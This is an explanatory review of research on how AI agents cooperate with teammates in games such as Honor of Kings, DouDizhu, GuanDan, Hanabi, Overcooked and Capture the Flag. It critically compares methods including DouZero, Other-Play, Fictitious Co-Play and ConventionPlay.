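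Macro-goals made almost no difference to win rates against the public. In about 100,000 matches in April 2021, agents with macro-goals won 97.81% and agents without them won 97.77%. Supervised agents like JueWu-SL won 93.10% of another 50,000 matches. The players knew they were facing an AI system but not which one.

The difference was much larger with unusual line-ups. In one, a strong assassin takes neutral monsters from the enemy's side of the map in the first two minutes. Human players took an average of 0.56 of the two available, agents with macro-goals took 0.66, and ordinary self-play agents took none. Macro-goals raised the team's rating by 560 Elo points with this line-up, which corresponds to winning about 96% of games against the ordinary agents, and by 312 points with a line-up that gives the marksman two lanes' worth of resources. So agents that beat people almost every time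 with their usual division of work can still use it with line-ups it suits badly.

### Human habits or self-taught ones

Learning from people needs less computation. Training JueWu-SL took about 36 hours per hero on 16 graphics processors, or roughly 23,000 processor-hours for 40 heroes. The 2020 system used 320 faster graphics processors for 336 hours, or about 108,000 processor-hours, plus 35,000 ordinary processor cores.

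Supervised learning needs many good human games for every hero, and a newly released hero has none. Agents trained this way also inherit gaps in human experience or in the selection of examples, which may be why JueWu-SL was unprepared for the jungle invasions. Agents trained by self-play can find better ways to divide the work, but a human teammate may expect the usual human opening.

Agents can also win without learning to fight together. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained five heroes with a shared network in a learned simulation of a smaller game of the same type. They won 70% of 600 real games from one side of the map. They won none from the other side, but the opposing network also won none from that side when it played itself. The winning heroes were in a group 9% of the time, compared with 54% for the opposing network, and died 3.3 times for every kill.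 They won by putting pressure on the whole map. Kieto attributes this to the simulation, which modelled lanes and towers well but often missed stuns and deaths.

### Language models as planners

Recent work uses large language models for macro-strategy. *Think in Games* (Liao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Tencent system that receives a text description of what one Honor of Kings player can see. The system picks from 40 team-level actions, such as "Push Top Lane" or "Secure Dragon", and explains its choice. In training, it received a reward of 1 if its choice matched what the human player did in a recorded game and 0 otherwise. The best version matched the human player's action 90.91% of the time, up from 82.89% before training.

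That figure measures agreement with human players, not how many games the advice would win. The system advises one player and doesn't control any heroes. In one example, it recommended joining a teammate to destroy a turret, which would work only if the teammate stayed to help. Five players who each followed such a system might settle on the same plan, as JueWu-SL's agents did, but Liao and colleagues did not test this. A related project, *What-If Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), trains a model to predict how an Honor of Kings match would change after different actions.

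*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to control a team in a simpler game between two teams of two. A team wins by holding a zone for a total of eight seconds and loses half its progress whenever a member dies. About twice a second, Google's Gemma 3 27B model receives a summary of the whole team's situation and picks one of four skills for each agent: going to the zone, fighting, holding the zone or retreating to recover health. Separate networks trained by reinforcement learning carry out these skills.

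The language-model team won 67.0% of 1,000 games against agents trained end to end without separate skills and lost 19.2%, with the rest drawn. The end-to-end agents killed about twice as often as they died, so poor fighting did not cause their losses. Against a hand-written program, the language-model team won 46.4% of games and lost 51.5%, a gap that chance could explain. It won 25.6% of 90 games against pairs of people, compared with 13.3% for the hand-written program and 1.1% for the end-to-end agents.

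These results are weak evidence that the language model worked out how to cooperate. Its instructions already included the rule that when one agent holds the zone, the other should fight nearby. The planner also had information about both teammates, while each end-to-end agent had only its own observations. Hösch and colleagues did not test how much of the advantage came from the instructions or the extra information.

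The planner chooses both agents' skills in a single answer, which avoids the coordination problem because neither agent has to predict what the other will do. But the number of possible combinations grows quickly with team size. If each agent has four skills, two agents have 16 combinations and five have 1,024. The planner also has to receive information and send back its choices before the situation changes. Li and colleagues consider central control rarely practical in real-time games for such reasons. If a teammate is a person, the planner can't choose that person's next move, so the other agents again have to predict it.

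## How do DouDizhu agents cooperate through the cards they play?

Each peasant in DouDizhu has to decide alone, and can help the other only through plays and passes that the landlord also sees. A planner that chose moves for both peasants would be cheating, because it would have to see both hands.

### Leading low

Suppose a peasant has the lead and holds a 3, a 4 and an ace. The other peasant plays next and has one card left, and the landlord has two. The first peasant can work out from the cards already played that the other two players hold a 4, a jack and a 2, but not who holds which. In DouDizhu a 2 beats an ace, and only jokers and bombs beat a 2.

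The ace looks like the best card for winning the trick, since only the 2 can beat it. But if the landlord has the 2, they will beat the ace and then go out with their last card. The table shows who wins if the landlord plays well:

| First peasant leads | Partner holds the 4 | Partner holds the jack | Partner holds the 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Peasants | Peasants | Peasants |
| 4 | Landlord | Peasants | Peasants |
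| Ace | Landlord | Landlord | Peasants |

The 3 is the only lead that always wins, because it is the weakest card and the partner can beat it with any of the three cards they might hold. A peasant without a 3 would have to guess the partner's card, and the partner's earlier passes would help. For example, if the partner passed on a single 10 when this was already their only card, it must be the 4, because either of the others would have beaten the 10 and won the game.

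Leading a 3 also gives the landlord a strong hint that the peasant wants their partner to go out. The landlord can't use the hint here because the partner plays first. If the landlord sat between the peasants and held the 2, they could beat the 3 with it and go out on the next lead.

DouZero faced a similar choice in a game on Botzone, where its partner was next to play and had one card left. Zha and colleagues report that it valued leading a 3 at 0.971 and leading a 4 at 0.808, on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1. These values correspond to winning chances of 98.6% and 90.4%. The partner's card was no higher than a 4, so leading the 4 would not have let its partner go out. In another game, a peasant with a hand good enough to win alone passed on its partner's three of a kind and let the partner finish.

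### How DouZero learned to do this

DouZero learns by a Monte Carlo method, which estimates the value of a play from the final results of games in which an agent made it:

1. The networks for the three seats play a random deal. Each picks the play with its highest estimate, or a random play 1% of the time.
2. When the game ends, every play by either peasant receives the same result, *r*. In the version trained to win games, *r* is 1 if either peasant went out first and −1 if the landlord did.
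3. Each network adjusts its estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*) for the plays *a* it made in situations *s*, so as to reduce the squared error (*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *r*)².

DouDizhu has 27,472 possible plays, too many to learn separately. DouZero encodes each play as a grid with a column for each rank and rows that show how many cards of that rank the play contains. If the network learns that three kings with a spare 3 is a good play, it can also rate three jacks with a spare 3 more highly. The network also receives the last 15 moves and the number of cards in each of the other hands, which is enough to learn that a low single works well when the partner has one card left.

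DouZero's training objective has no separate term for cooperation, and Zha and colleagues list explicit modelling of it as future work. A peasant that leads a 3 gets a result of 1 when its partner goes out, the same as if it had gone out itself. The shared result also credits plays that contributed nothing, but this noise averages out over enough games. Zha and colleagues trained DouZero for 30 days on one server.

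Leading low is fairly easy to learn because the partner's best response is obvious. A subtler signal, such as a particular lead that meant "I have a pair of kings", would help only after the partner had learned to interpret it. The landlord's network trains against the same peasants, so it could learn the signal too. DouZero's peasants also have nothing like the private coin toss behind a TMECor, because after training they always choose the play with the highest estimate. Zha and colleagues did not test whether the peasants signal to each other this way.

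### What the win rates show

Zha and colleagues compared DouZero with DeltaDou, an earlier program by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2019). DeltaDou infers the hidden hands and searches through possible continuations, and it plays about as well as top human players. Against DeltaDou, DouZero won 48.7% of games as landlord and 68.4% as the peasants. When DouZero played itself, the landlord won 41.6% of games and the peasants won 58.4%. Its win rate was therefore higher against DeltaDou by 7.1 percentage points as landlord and 10.0 as the peasants. Zha and colleagues suggest that DouZero's larger advantage as the peasants may come from cooperation skills that other programs lack.

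But the increase of 10.0 points comes from changing the landlord, while DouZero's peasants stay the same. To measure what its peasants add, one has to keep the landlord fixed and change the peasants. The results allow this comparison:

| Landlord's win rate | Against DouZero's peasants | Against DeltaDou's peasants |
|---|---|---|
| DouZero as landlord | 41.6% | 48.7% |
| DeltaDou as landlord | 31.6% | 41.2% |

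Replacing DeltaDou's peasants with DouZero's gains the team 7.1 points against one landlord and 9.6 against the other. Replacing DeltaDou's landlord with DouZero's gains 10.0 and 7.5 points against the two peasant teams. DouZero's advantage is therefore about as large for the landlord, who has no teammate, as for the two peasants together. Its gains over a program trained on human games are also similar, averaging 15.5 points for the peasants and 16.4 for the landlord. DouZero's peasants may still cooperate well, but there is no sign in these figures that cooperation explains its lead.

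Two peasants who choose legal plays at random win 65.4% of games against a landlord who does the same, so the peasants' high win rate is not evidence of cooperation either. The tests also assigned the landlord role without regard to the cards, whereas players normally bid for it when they have a strong hand. *AlphaDou* (2024) notes that earlier research mostly ignored bidding or used random bids.

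### Peasants from different programs

A better test is to replace one peasant at a time. If two peasants depend on habits they developed together, a mixed pair should do worse than the average of the two matching pairs. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *PerfectDou*, report such a test, a small example of cross-play, for DouZero and their own program, PerfectDou. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), both programs used plain self-play, so neither had practised with the other. The peasants' win rates over 100,000 deals, each played six times, were:

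| Peasants | Against PerfectDou as landlord | Against DouZero as landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Two from DouZero | 54.8% | 57.9% |
| One from each | 57.6% | 60.5% |
| Two from PerfectDou | 61.1% | 63.7% |

The mixed pairs came within 0.4 points of the midpoint between the matching pairs. They did a little worse by score, falling about 0.04 points per game below the midpoint, while the matching pairs were about 0.2 points apart. Habits that work only with a familiar partner therefore seem to matter little in DouDizhu, at least between these two programs.

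Yang and colleagues conclude from the same results that PerfectDou cooperates better with its teammate than DouZero does. But PerfectDou could have achieved similar results by playing its own cards better, without cooperating more. Comparing the two programs also can't reveal cooperation that both learned, such as leading a low card to a partner with one card left. Researchers could measure this cooperation by training a peasant without information about its partner's cards and plays, and seeing how much the team's win rate fell. Neither paper reports such an experiment.

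PerfectDou also won 62.5% of 1,260 games against skilled human players. This win rate combines games where two agents played against a human landlord with games where an agent and a human were the peasants against another agent. It therefore doesn't show how well PerfectDou played with a human partner.

### Training with hidden cards and balanced deals

PerfectDou follows Tencent's 2020 Honor of Kings system in showing hidden information, here all three hands, only to the value function. The full information also makes it possible to calculate *N*, the smallest number of plays a player would need to empty their hand if nobody interfered. The peasants' lead is then

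*N*(landlord) − the smaller of *N*(first peasant) and *N*(second peasant).

Both peasants receive a reward when their lead over the landlord grows and a penalty when it shrinks. If the landlord needs five more plays to finish and the peasants need three and seven, the lead is 2, the difference between the landlord and the peasant closer to finishing. The lead falls to 1 if the landlord gets down to four, but doesn't change if the second peasant goes from seven to five. The second peasant therefore gets more reward for helping its partner or blocking the landlord than for getting rid of its own cards.

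Yang and colleagues designed this reward partly to encourage cooperation, but their agents won just as often without it. After equal training, the agents won 54.0% of games against DouZero without the reward and 52.4% with it. Their average score was better with the reward, at 0.01 points per game compared with −0.20 without it, so they may have learned more about when to risk a bomb than about how to work together.

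The final version of PerfectDou won 54.3% of its games against DouZero. PerfectDou's code page, by Netease Games AI Lab, lists a later version of DouZero with a different network design that beats PerfectDou in 52.1% of games. Luo, Tan and colleagues used hidden information in another way in *Enhanced DouDiZhu Card Game Strategy Using Oracle Guiding*. Their agents could see everyone's cards at the start of training and gradually lost this view, and they also became stronger than DouZero.

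In *DouZero+*, Youpeng Zhao, Jian Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained an extra network to predict the next player's hand and gave its predictions to DouZero. To check that such information was useful, they first let agents see the next player's actual cards, which helped the peasants much more than the landlord. The predictions also mainly helped the peasants. The researchers suggest that a peasant can use the information both to choose cards the landlord can't beat and to cooperate with its partner.

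The network predicts the next player's hand, which is the partner's for the peasant who plays just after the landlord and the landlord's for the other peasant. *DouZero+* combines the two peasants' results, so they don't show whether the agents gained more from information about their partner or about their opponent.

The second change was a "coach" network that estimates the landlord's chance of winning from the three starting hands. Training skipped deals that were too one-sided, such as one where the coach estimated a 99.3% chance for the landlord. Skipping these deals helped more than predicting hands did, and again the peasants gained most. The combined system stayed in the top five of more than 400 programs on Botzone and held first place for several months, while DouZero had fallen to about 20th. Balanced deals give peasants more games where cooperation decides the result, but they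 also give every player more practice with close decisions.

### GuanDan and counting cooperative moves

GuanDan is a related Chinese game for two fixed pairs, played with two packs of cards. A pair wins a round when either member goes out first, and it moves up three levels if the other member finishes second, two if third and one if last. A player's finishing place therefore still matters after their partner has gone out, whereas DouDizhu ends at that point.

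*DanZero* (2022) applied DouZero's learning method to this game. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2023) report in *DanZero+* that the resulting program clearly beat programs based on hand-written rules. They then strengthened it by using the trained model to help a second learning method cope with the huge number of possible plays.

Yanggong, Pan and Wang (2024), in *Mastering the Game of Guandan with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Regulating*, argue that agents like DouZero cooperate too little because they are trained only to maximise their own win rate. This is not obviously a problem when partners always win together, since an agent that maximises its own win rate also maximises its partner's. Their program, GuanZero, has inputs that tell the network whether a play belongs to one of three types:

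- "cooperating" means passing when the player could have beaten a combination their partner recently played;
- "assisting" means leading a combination with fewer cards than the partner has left, so that the partner may be able to answer it;
- "dwarfing" means leading a combination with more cards than one of the opponents has left, which makes it hard for that opponent to answer.

These inputs carry no reward, so the network must learn when each type of play helps. In one round, an agent with 12 cards led its lowest single card because its partner had only four left. The partner answered with a joker, and the pair finished first and second. GuanZero won 75% or 77% of rounds against agents built on DouZero's method, depending on which side it played.

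The labels make it possible to count cooperative plays. Yanggong and colleagues define the cooperating rate as the share of opportunities in which an agent passes instead of beating its partner. GuanZero's rate was well above 33%, the rate for agents that play at random, but the paper doesn't report a rate for the DouZero-based agents it beat. The rate is also a poor measure of cooperation, because a player with no interest in their partner would often pass to save high cards, and a good partner should sometimes take over the lead. Yanggong and colleagues warn that the cooperating rate and the win rate need not rise together.

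### Language models as card partners

Language models can learn these games by copying the specialised programs. In *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?*, Wang, Bie and colleagues (2025) trained models on moves by DouZero and DanZero and tested them against rule-based programs. The best model trained on a mixture of eight games won 88.2% of DouDizhu games and 69.8% of GuanDan rounds. GPT-4o, now an old model, won 18.0% and 1.9% without such training.

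The larger of two Qwen2.5 models trained only on DouDizhu turned out to be a much worse peasant:

| Model | Win rate as landlord | Win rate as peasants |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 82.8% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 85.8% | 57.0% |

Wang, Bie and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause, because it included only the winning side's moves. When the peasants won, the data included both peasants' moves, even if one had contributed most to the win. DouZero's training also credits both peasants, but it can correct for this by learning from lost games. A model that imitates winners copies their useless moves along with the useful ones. The data can't be the whole explanation, however, because the smaller model learned from the same games.

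Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering LLMs in Decision Games through Algorithmic Data Synthesis*, tested their DouDizhu model only as the landlord, who has no teammate, so that a partner's ability would not affect the result. The model won 41% of games against DouZero's peasants, close to the 43% DouZero won in the same position.

*LLMs as Agentic Cooperative Players in Multiplayer UNO* (Romano Martinez and Roberts, 2025) measured help to a partner more directly. In UNO, players race to empty their hands and can make opponents draw cards or miss a turn. In the paper's three-player games, two rule-based programs played to win, and a language model was told to help one of them. The model was scored on its partner's win rate, so it got no credit for winning itself.

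The partner won 35.00% of games when the third player made random moves. The best result with a language model as the third player was 35.96%, with Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) over 7,000 games. Of the eight combinations of model and prompting method, only this one was statistically significant at the 5% level. With eight tests, the chance of at least one passing by luck is about one in three, so the evidence that any of the models helped is weak. Even a clear improvement over random moves could have come from better play in general rather than cooperation. A stronger experiment would also put the same model in the same seat and tell it to win for itself, so that only its goal changed.

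## Why do trained teams fail with new teammates, and which training helps?

In the lever game, two players who cannot communicate each pick one of ten levers, and they score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1.0 and the tenth gives 0.9. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) used the game to show how a team that plays perfectly can fail with new partners.

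Agents that learn by self-play settle on one of the nine better levers and score 1.0 every time with their training partners. Those nine levers differ only in their labels, so each training run may settle on a different one. Two agents from separate runs match about one time in nine and average 0.11. An agent that doesn't rely on arbitrary labels picks the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out, and always matches a partner trained the same way. Self-play would never settle on that lever, because two agents that learn together can score 1.0 with any of the others.

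Cross-play tests agents by teaming up ones from separate training runs. The gap between a team's self-play score and its cross-play score shows how much it depends on conventions from its own training. In the lever game, self-play agents score 1.0 with their training partners but 0.11 in cross-play. The mixed DouDizhu pairs from DouZero and PerfectDou showed almost no gap, so not every game has this problem.

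### Removing arbitrary choices

Other-Play changes self-play so that an agent cannot count on its partner to share its labels. Let *φ* be a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1.0 levers, and let *J* be the team's average score. Self-play looks for the policy *π* that maximises *J*(*π*, *π*). Other-Play maximises

the average over all *φ* of *J*(*π*, *φ*(*π*)).

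An agent that always picks lever 3 now meets a partner who is equally likely to pick any of the nine better levers, so it averages 0.11 even in training. Relabelling never moves the 0.9 lever, so two agents who both choose it always match and score 0.9. In practice, the training program gives each player its own random relabelling at the start of every game.

Hu and colleagues tested this in Hanabi, a card game in which players cooperate to lay out coloured cards in order. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can use a turn to give a hint about colour or number. A perfect score is 25. The relabellings swapped colours, because this leaves the game unchanged. Some agents were also trained to predict whether each of their own cards was safe to play or discard.

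| Training | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

One self-play agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play removed most such conventions while barely lowering self-play performance. The prediction task helped slightly more, probably because it encouraged agents to use hints for their literal meaning.

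The Other-Play agent also did better with people. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with it and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random seed (the number that sets the random choices in a training run). A good cross-play score among similar agents therefore doesn't guarantee good play with people.

Other-Play needs a designer to supply the relabellings, and it doesn't remove conventions that those relabellings leave unchanged. One of the Hanabi agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and swapping the colours doesn't change that convention. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives a simpler example. Two players choose between two levers twice, see each other's first choice before making the second, and lose a point if they fail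 to match. At first, they can do no better than choose at random. If they happen to match, they could both repeat their choice or both switch. Both policies are optimal under Other-Play, but if one player repeats and the other switches, their second choices will never match.

Language models have the same difficulty, although they can read what the labels mean. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested them on a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The team gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can give up 5 points to show Bob the animal, or turn a light on or off without losing any. If the players' interpretations of the light agree only half the time, using it earns nothing on average, so two strangers should choose to show the animal and earn a certain 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro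 turned the light on for a cat, but GPT-5.2 took the light to mean a dog. In its reasoning, each model treated its own interpretation as the usual one.

Hayler and colleagues then added a short written rule against arbitrary conventions to both players' instructions, and the models consistently took the 5 points. Across nine small games, the rule reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. The players still coordinate before play, but they agree on a principle instead of a plan for the particular game. The rule can make agents too cautious, because it also discouraged them from forming a convention during play when they had time. Stronger models are not reliably better at this. The small Qwen3-14B usually made the safe choice, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did far worse, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol shows the animal much less often than GPT-5.2.

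### Practising with many partners

Other-Play works best when the partner has learned by the same principle. An agent can instead prepare for partners who do have arbitrary conventions by practising with many of them. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, call their version Fictitious Co-Play (FCP):

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random start.
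2. Save three versions of each: untrained, partly trained (at half its final reward) and fully trained.
3. Freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent to score as well as possible with partners drawn from them.

Because the partners never change, the new agent has to adapt to them. Partners trained from different starts follow different conventions, and their saved versions differ in skill. Strouse and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, the cooking game, with partners the agent had not trained with. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game in five kitchens.

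| New partner | FCP | FCP with fully trained partners only | The same, with varied network designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of a human player | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Other self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Removing the weaker partners from training cut the score with the human model by more than half, so conflicting conventions only partly explain why trained teams fail. A self-play agent's partner improves as the agent does, so by the end of training the agent has little recent practice with a partner who is slow or makes mistakes. Varying the networks' design helped only when the weaker partners were missing. In a study with 114 people, FCP agents also scored higher than agents trained by self-play or with a model of human play, and the participants preferred the FCP agents as partners.

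Population training would fail in the lever game because fully trained self-play partners never pick the 0.9 lever. An agent that practises with them learns to pick one of the other levers and usually fails to match a new partner's choice. Hu and colleagues also tried training a population of agents in Hanabi but did not get high cross-play scores. A population helps most when an agent can see what its partner is doing early enough to adjust, as in Overcooked.

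### Deliberately incompatible partners

Training runs with different random starts may still learn the same convention if it is easy to find. LIPO, which Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul introduced in 2023, encourages different conventions by training each policy to score well with itself but badly with the other policies in the population. In the lever game, a second policy would be rewarded for choosing a different lever from the first, and a large enough population could cover all ten levers. An agent then trains with the whole population, as in FCP.

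However, low cross-play scores don't always indicate useful differences. A policy could score low by playing badly whenever its partner does something unfamiliar, and practicing with such a partner would teach an agent little about cooperation.

*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) used LIPO as a baseline in three two-player tasks, and LIPO did not consistently beat FCP. When all conventions were equally good, the two had similar scores in two of the tasks with partners who each followed one convention, but LIPO scored lower in the third, at 74.1 against 90.0. It also scored lower in all three tasks when some conventions gave higher rewards than others. The comparison is not entirely fair to LIPO, because its populations had 5 to 20 policies, while FCP's had 30 or 40.

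### Working out what kind of partner this is

An agent can also keep a separate policy for each type of partner and work out during play which one it needs. A method called PLASTIC does this with Bayes' rule:

*P*(type | action) ∝ *P*(action | type) × *P*(type).

Suppose a cook is equally likely to be a type that fetches onions 80% of the time or one that does so 20% of the time. After the cook fetches onions once, the probability that it is the first type rises to 80%, and after a second time, to 94%.

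*RECOLLAB* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) compared three ways of recognising five types of Overcooked partner: a language model given a summary of the partner's behaviour, a simple statistical classifier, and PLASTIC. Each method used the start of a game to identify the partner, then chose a policy for the rest. The language model identified the partner correctly in 35% to 66% of games, depending on the kitchen, but in 77% to 96% when it also received similar examples from past games.

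Identifying a partner's type more accurately didn't always raise the team's score. In one kitchen, the language model with examples was right 77% of the time and PLASTIC 69%, but PLASTIC's team scored 201 and the language model's 182. In another, the language model was right 96% of the time, but its team scored 146, compared with 188 for an agent told the partner's type in advance. The time spent watching the partner probably explains some of that gap. The larger limitation is that the method chooses from a fixed list of five types, so it has to treat a partner of any other type as one of those five.

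### Capture the Flag

DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents are the main example of training with changing teammates in a game between teams. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes their training in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. A player scores by taking the flag from the opponents' base and bringing it home while their own team's flag is there. Tagging an opponent makes them drop any flag they are carrying and sends them back to their base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Every game has a newly generated map, so agents can't memorise routes.

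Each agent saw only the image from its own viewpoint and the points on its scoreboard, and its network could not exchange data directly with its teammate's. These agents are therefore better evidence about how teammates cooperate when they have separate information than OpenAI Five, whose heroes shared nearly all of theirs.

DeepMind trained 30 agents at the same time. It drew the teammates and opponents for each training game from these agents, favouring those of similar skill so that either side could win. Each agent therefore had to learn to win with whichever teammate it got.

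**The agents also learned their own rewards.** The scoreboard recorded 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, and each agent had its own weight for each kind. Its reward was

*r* = the sum over events of (the agent's weight for the event × the points for it).

Reinforcement learning improved each agent's play under its current reward weights. A slower process compared the agents by how often their teams won, and replaced weak agents with slightly altered copies of stronger ones and their reward weights. Two teammates could have different rewards, but weights that led to team wins were more likely to be copied. OpenAI's designers instead wrote their rewards by hand and used team spirit to share them.

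The reward for picking up the flag started large and shrank as the agents improved, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing, and agents with hand-tuned rewards stopped improving before they reached the level of strong human players.

In a tournament on new maps, two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than two people. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams won about 5% of their games against agent pairs. In a separate study, two professional game testers, who could talk freely, practised for 12 hours against one fixed pair of agents. They still won 25% of games and drew 6.3%.

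Individual skill accounts for some of the agents' advantage over people. The agents reacted to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people, and 80% of their tags hit, compared with 48% of people's. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents won less often than before but still more often than people.

The agents also seemed to keep track of their teammates. One unit in an agent's network was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. Midway through training, the agents often followed their teammates, but later they mostly stopped and spent more time defending their base.

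Jaderberg and colleagues conclude that the agents can cooperate with teammates they have never met, including people. The results with mixed teams are consistent with this, but a highly skilled agent that ignored its partner could also have helped a person win. A better test would compare these agents with equally skilled ones that had always trained with the same partner.

Training a population together worked less well in Overcooked. Strouse and colleagues explain that agents with a purely shared reward have an incentive to play alike, so the population loses its variety. In Capture the Flag, opponents may counteract this by punishing predictable play. The game is also more forgiving, since one player can defend while the other attacks without matching their moves exactly. Even so, Jaderberg and colleagues list keeping the population diverse as a difficulty, and replacing weak agents with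 copies of strong ones probably makes this harder.

### When only some teammates are new

Ad hoc teamwork means cooperating with new teammates without prior agreement. Most research on it trains one agent to join a team of strangers. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) considers teams in which one developer supplies a varying number of the members, such as a warehouse crew with robots from two companies. Filling all of a developer's places with copies of one good ad hoc agent can fail, and a small game shows why.

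Three players each pick 0 or 1, and they win if exactly one of them picks 1. Suppose an agent plays with two strangers, who each pick 1 with probability 1/3. If the agent picks 0, the team wins when exactly one stranger picks 1, which happens with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. If the agent picks 1, the team wins when both strangers pick 0, which happens with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Training with two strangers therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy over another.

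Now suppose there is only one stranger and two copies of the agent, each picking 1 with probability *p*. They win with probability (1 − *p*)(1/3 + *p*), which is at most 4/9. If one agent always picks 0 and the other always picks 1, they win whenever the stranger picks 0, which happens 2/3 of the time. The two agents have to train together to learn this division of roles.

Policy Optimization with Agent Modelling (POAM) trains on teams with anywhere from one controlled agent to all but one, and strangers fill the other places. Each controlled agent summarises what it has seen and done as a list of numbers, and learns to predict its teammates' observations and actions from that summary. Its policy uses the same summary, so it can act differently with different teammates. The value function also learns from the strangers' experience, which helps early in training because the strangers are already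 competent. In the three-player game with two controlled agents, POAM scored 48.9 of a possible 50 on average, while copies of an agent trained alone with strangers scored 22.5.

Wang, Durugkar and colleagues then tested POAM in four StarCraft battles and a chase in which three predators pursue one prey. The unfamiliar teammates came from teams trained with five algorithms, including QMIX and MAPPO. In the chase, QMIX predators scored 23.3 with their own teammates but 2.7 when mixed with MAPPO predators. The researchers had chosen tasks where mixing teams lowered scores sharply and excluded several where it didn't, so the results don't show how common such incompatibility is.

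POAM scored higher than the alternatives in three of the five tasks. When the strangers came from new training runs, scores fell for both POAM and a version without the teammate predictions. POAM was clearly better than that version in three tasks and slightly better in the other two. The results were similar when the researchers used some of the five algorithms only for testing. Predicting teammates therefore helps an agent work with strangers, but it still does worse with them than with familiar partners.

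*Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAT-NAHT, which replaces POAM's separate decision-making with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The transformer takes in the recent observations and actions of all the controlled agents, then chooses their actions one at a time, taking account of those already chosen. In a StarCraft battle of three units against five, MAT-NAHT scored higher than a strengthened version of POAM with unseen teammates from all five algorithms, and it needed less than half as much training.

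This result covers only one battle, and the unseen teammates again came from new runs of familiar algorithms. The transformer also has an advantage over POAM during play because it combines the controlled agents' information and can coordinate their actions directly, so only the unfamiliar teammates remain hard to predict.

### Partners who know several conventions

An agent trained with partners who never adapt learns to follow. If a partner starts with a poor convention but could have used a better one, the agent goes along with the poor one. ConventionPlay trains agents to find out what their partner can do:

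1. Train 30 or 40 agents by self-play and test every pair in cross-play.
2. Group agents that score similarly with the same partners, and treat each group as a convention.
3. Train adaptive partners, each with agents from at least two of the conventions but never all of them.
4. Train the final agent with both the fixed and the adaptive partners.

A final agent that tries a better convention gains if the partner can follow it, and loses a little time if not. Sriraman and colleagues tested this in three tasks. The first is a matching game with eight actions and 20 rounds. In the second, two players must meet at one of six landmarks. In the third, Task-Relay, two players build an object with different tools. The table shows the average share of the best possible score that the agents got with each partner when every convention had a different value.

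| Task | Partner | FCP | LIPO | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | Fixed | 95% | 64% | 86% |
| Matching game | Adaptive | 39% | 51% | 81% |
| Landmarks | Fixed | 87% | 70% | 97% |
| Landmarks | Adaptive | 75% | 67% | 91% |
| Task-Relay | Fixed | 53% | 30% | 63% |
| Task-Relay | Adaptive | 18% | 1% | 67% |

In Task-Relay, two agents that have both learned to follow can wait for each other to choose a tool. ConventionPlay's agents usually break the deadlock by making the first move. In the matching game, when their partner was fixed on the worst convention, they tried other actions for three to six rounds, while most other agents gave in after one to three.

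Sriraman and colleagues report that, when conventions differ in value, ConventionPlay gains 10% to 50% with adaptive partners and loses 0% to 5% with fixed ones. The loss was larger in a version of Task-Relay where only some conventions were better than others. There, ConventionPlay scored 74.3 with fixed partners, while the best alternative scored 81.3. All three tasks have two players and no opponents. In a team game, an opponent could take advantage of the rounds spent trying things out.

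### Behaviour missing from the population

The main objection to these methods is that a population contains only the behaviour that its designers write or its random seeds produce. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) reports an example from Overcooked. CoMeDi, another method that looks for incompatible partners, produced a population that never learned to use tomatoes, and agents trained with this population cooperated poorly with people. The paper's own method, GAMMA, trains a model on recordings of partners and uses the model to generate new partners. GAMMA's agents played better with people than agents trained with FCP, CoMeDi or a third population method. But they also failed to learn about tomatoes when the recordings came from the CoMeDi population. The best results with people came from a version that also used recordings of human players.

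When some conventions are too rare in a training population, designers can correct the imbalance. Sriraman and colleagues built a game with four equally good conventions, but self-play mostly found the one that was much easier to find. Practising with each convention equally often raised the final agent's score by up to 40% when its partners were spread evenly over the four. This method can't help with a convention that no agent in the population has found.

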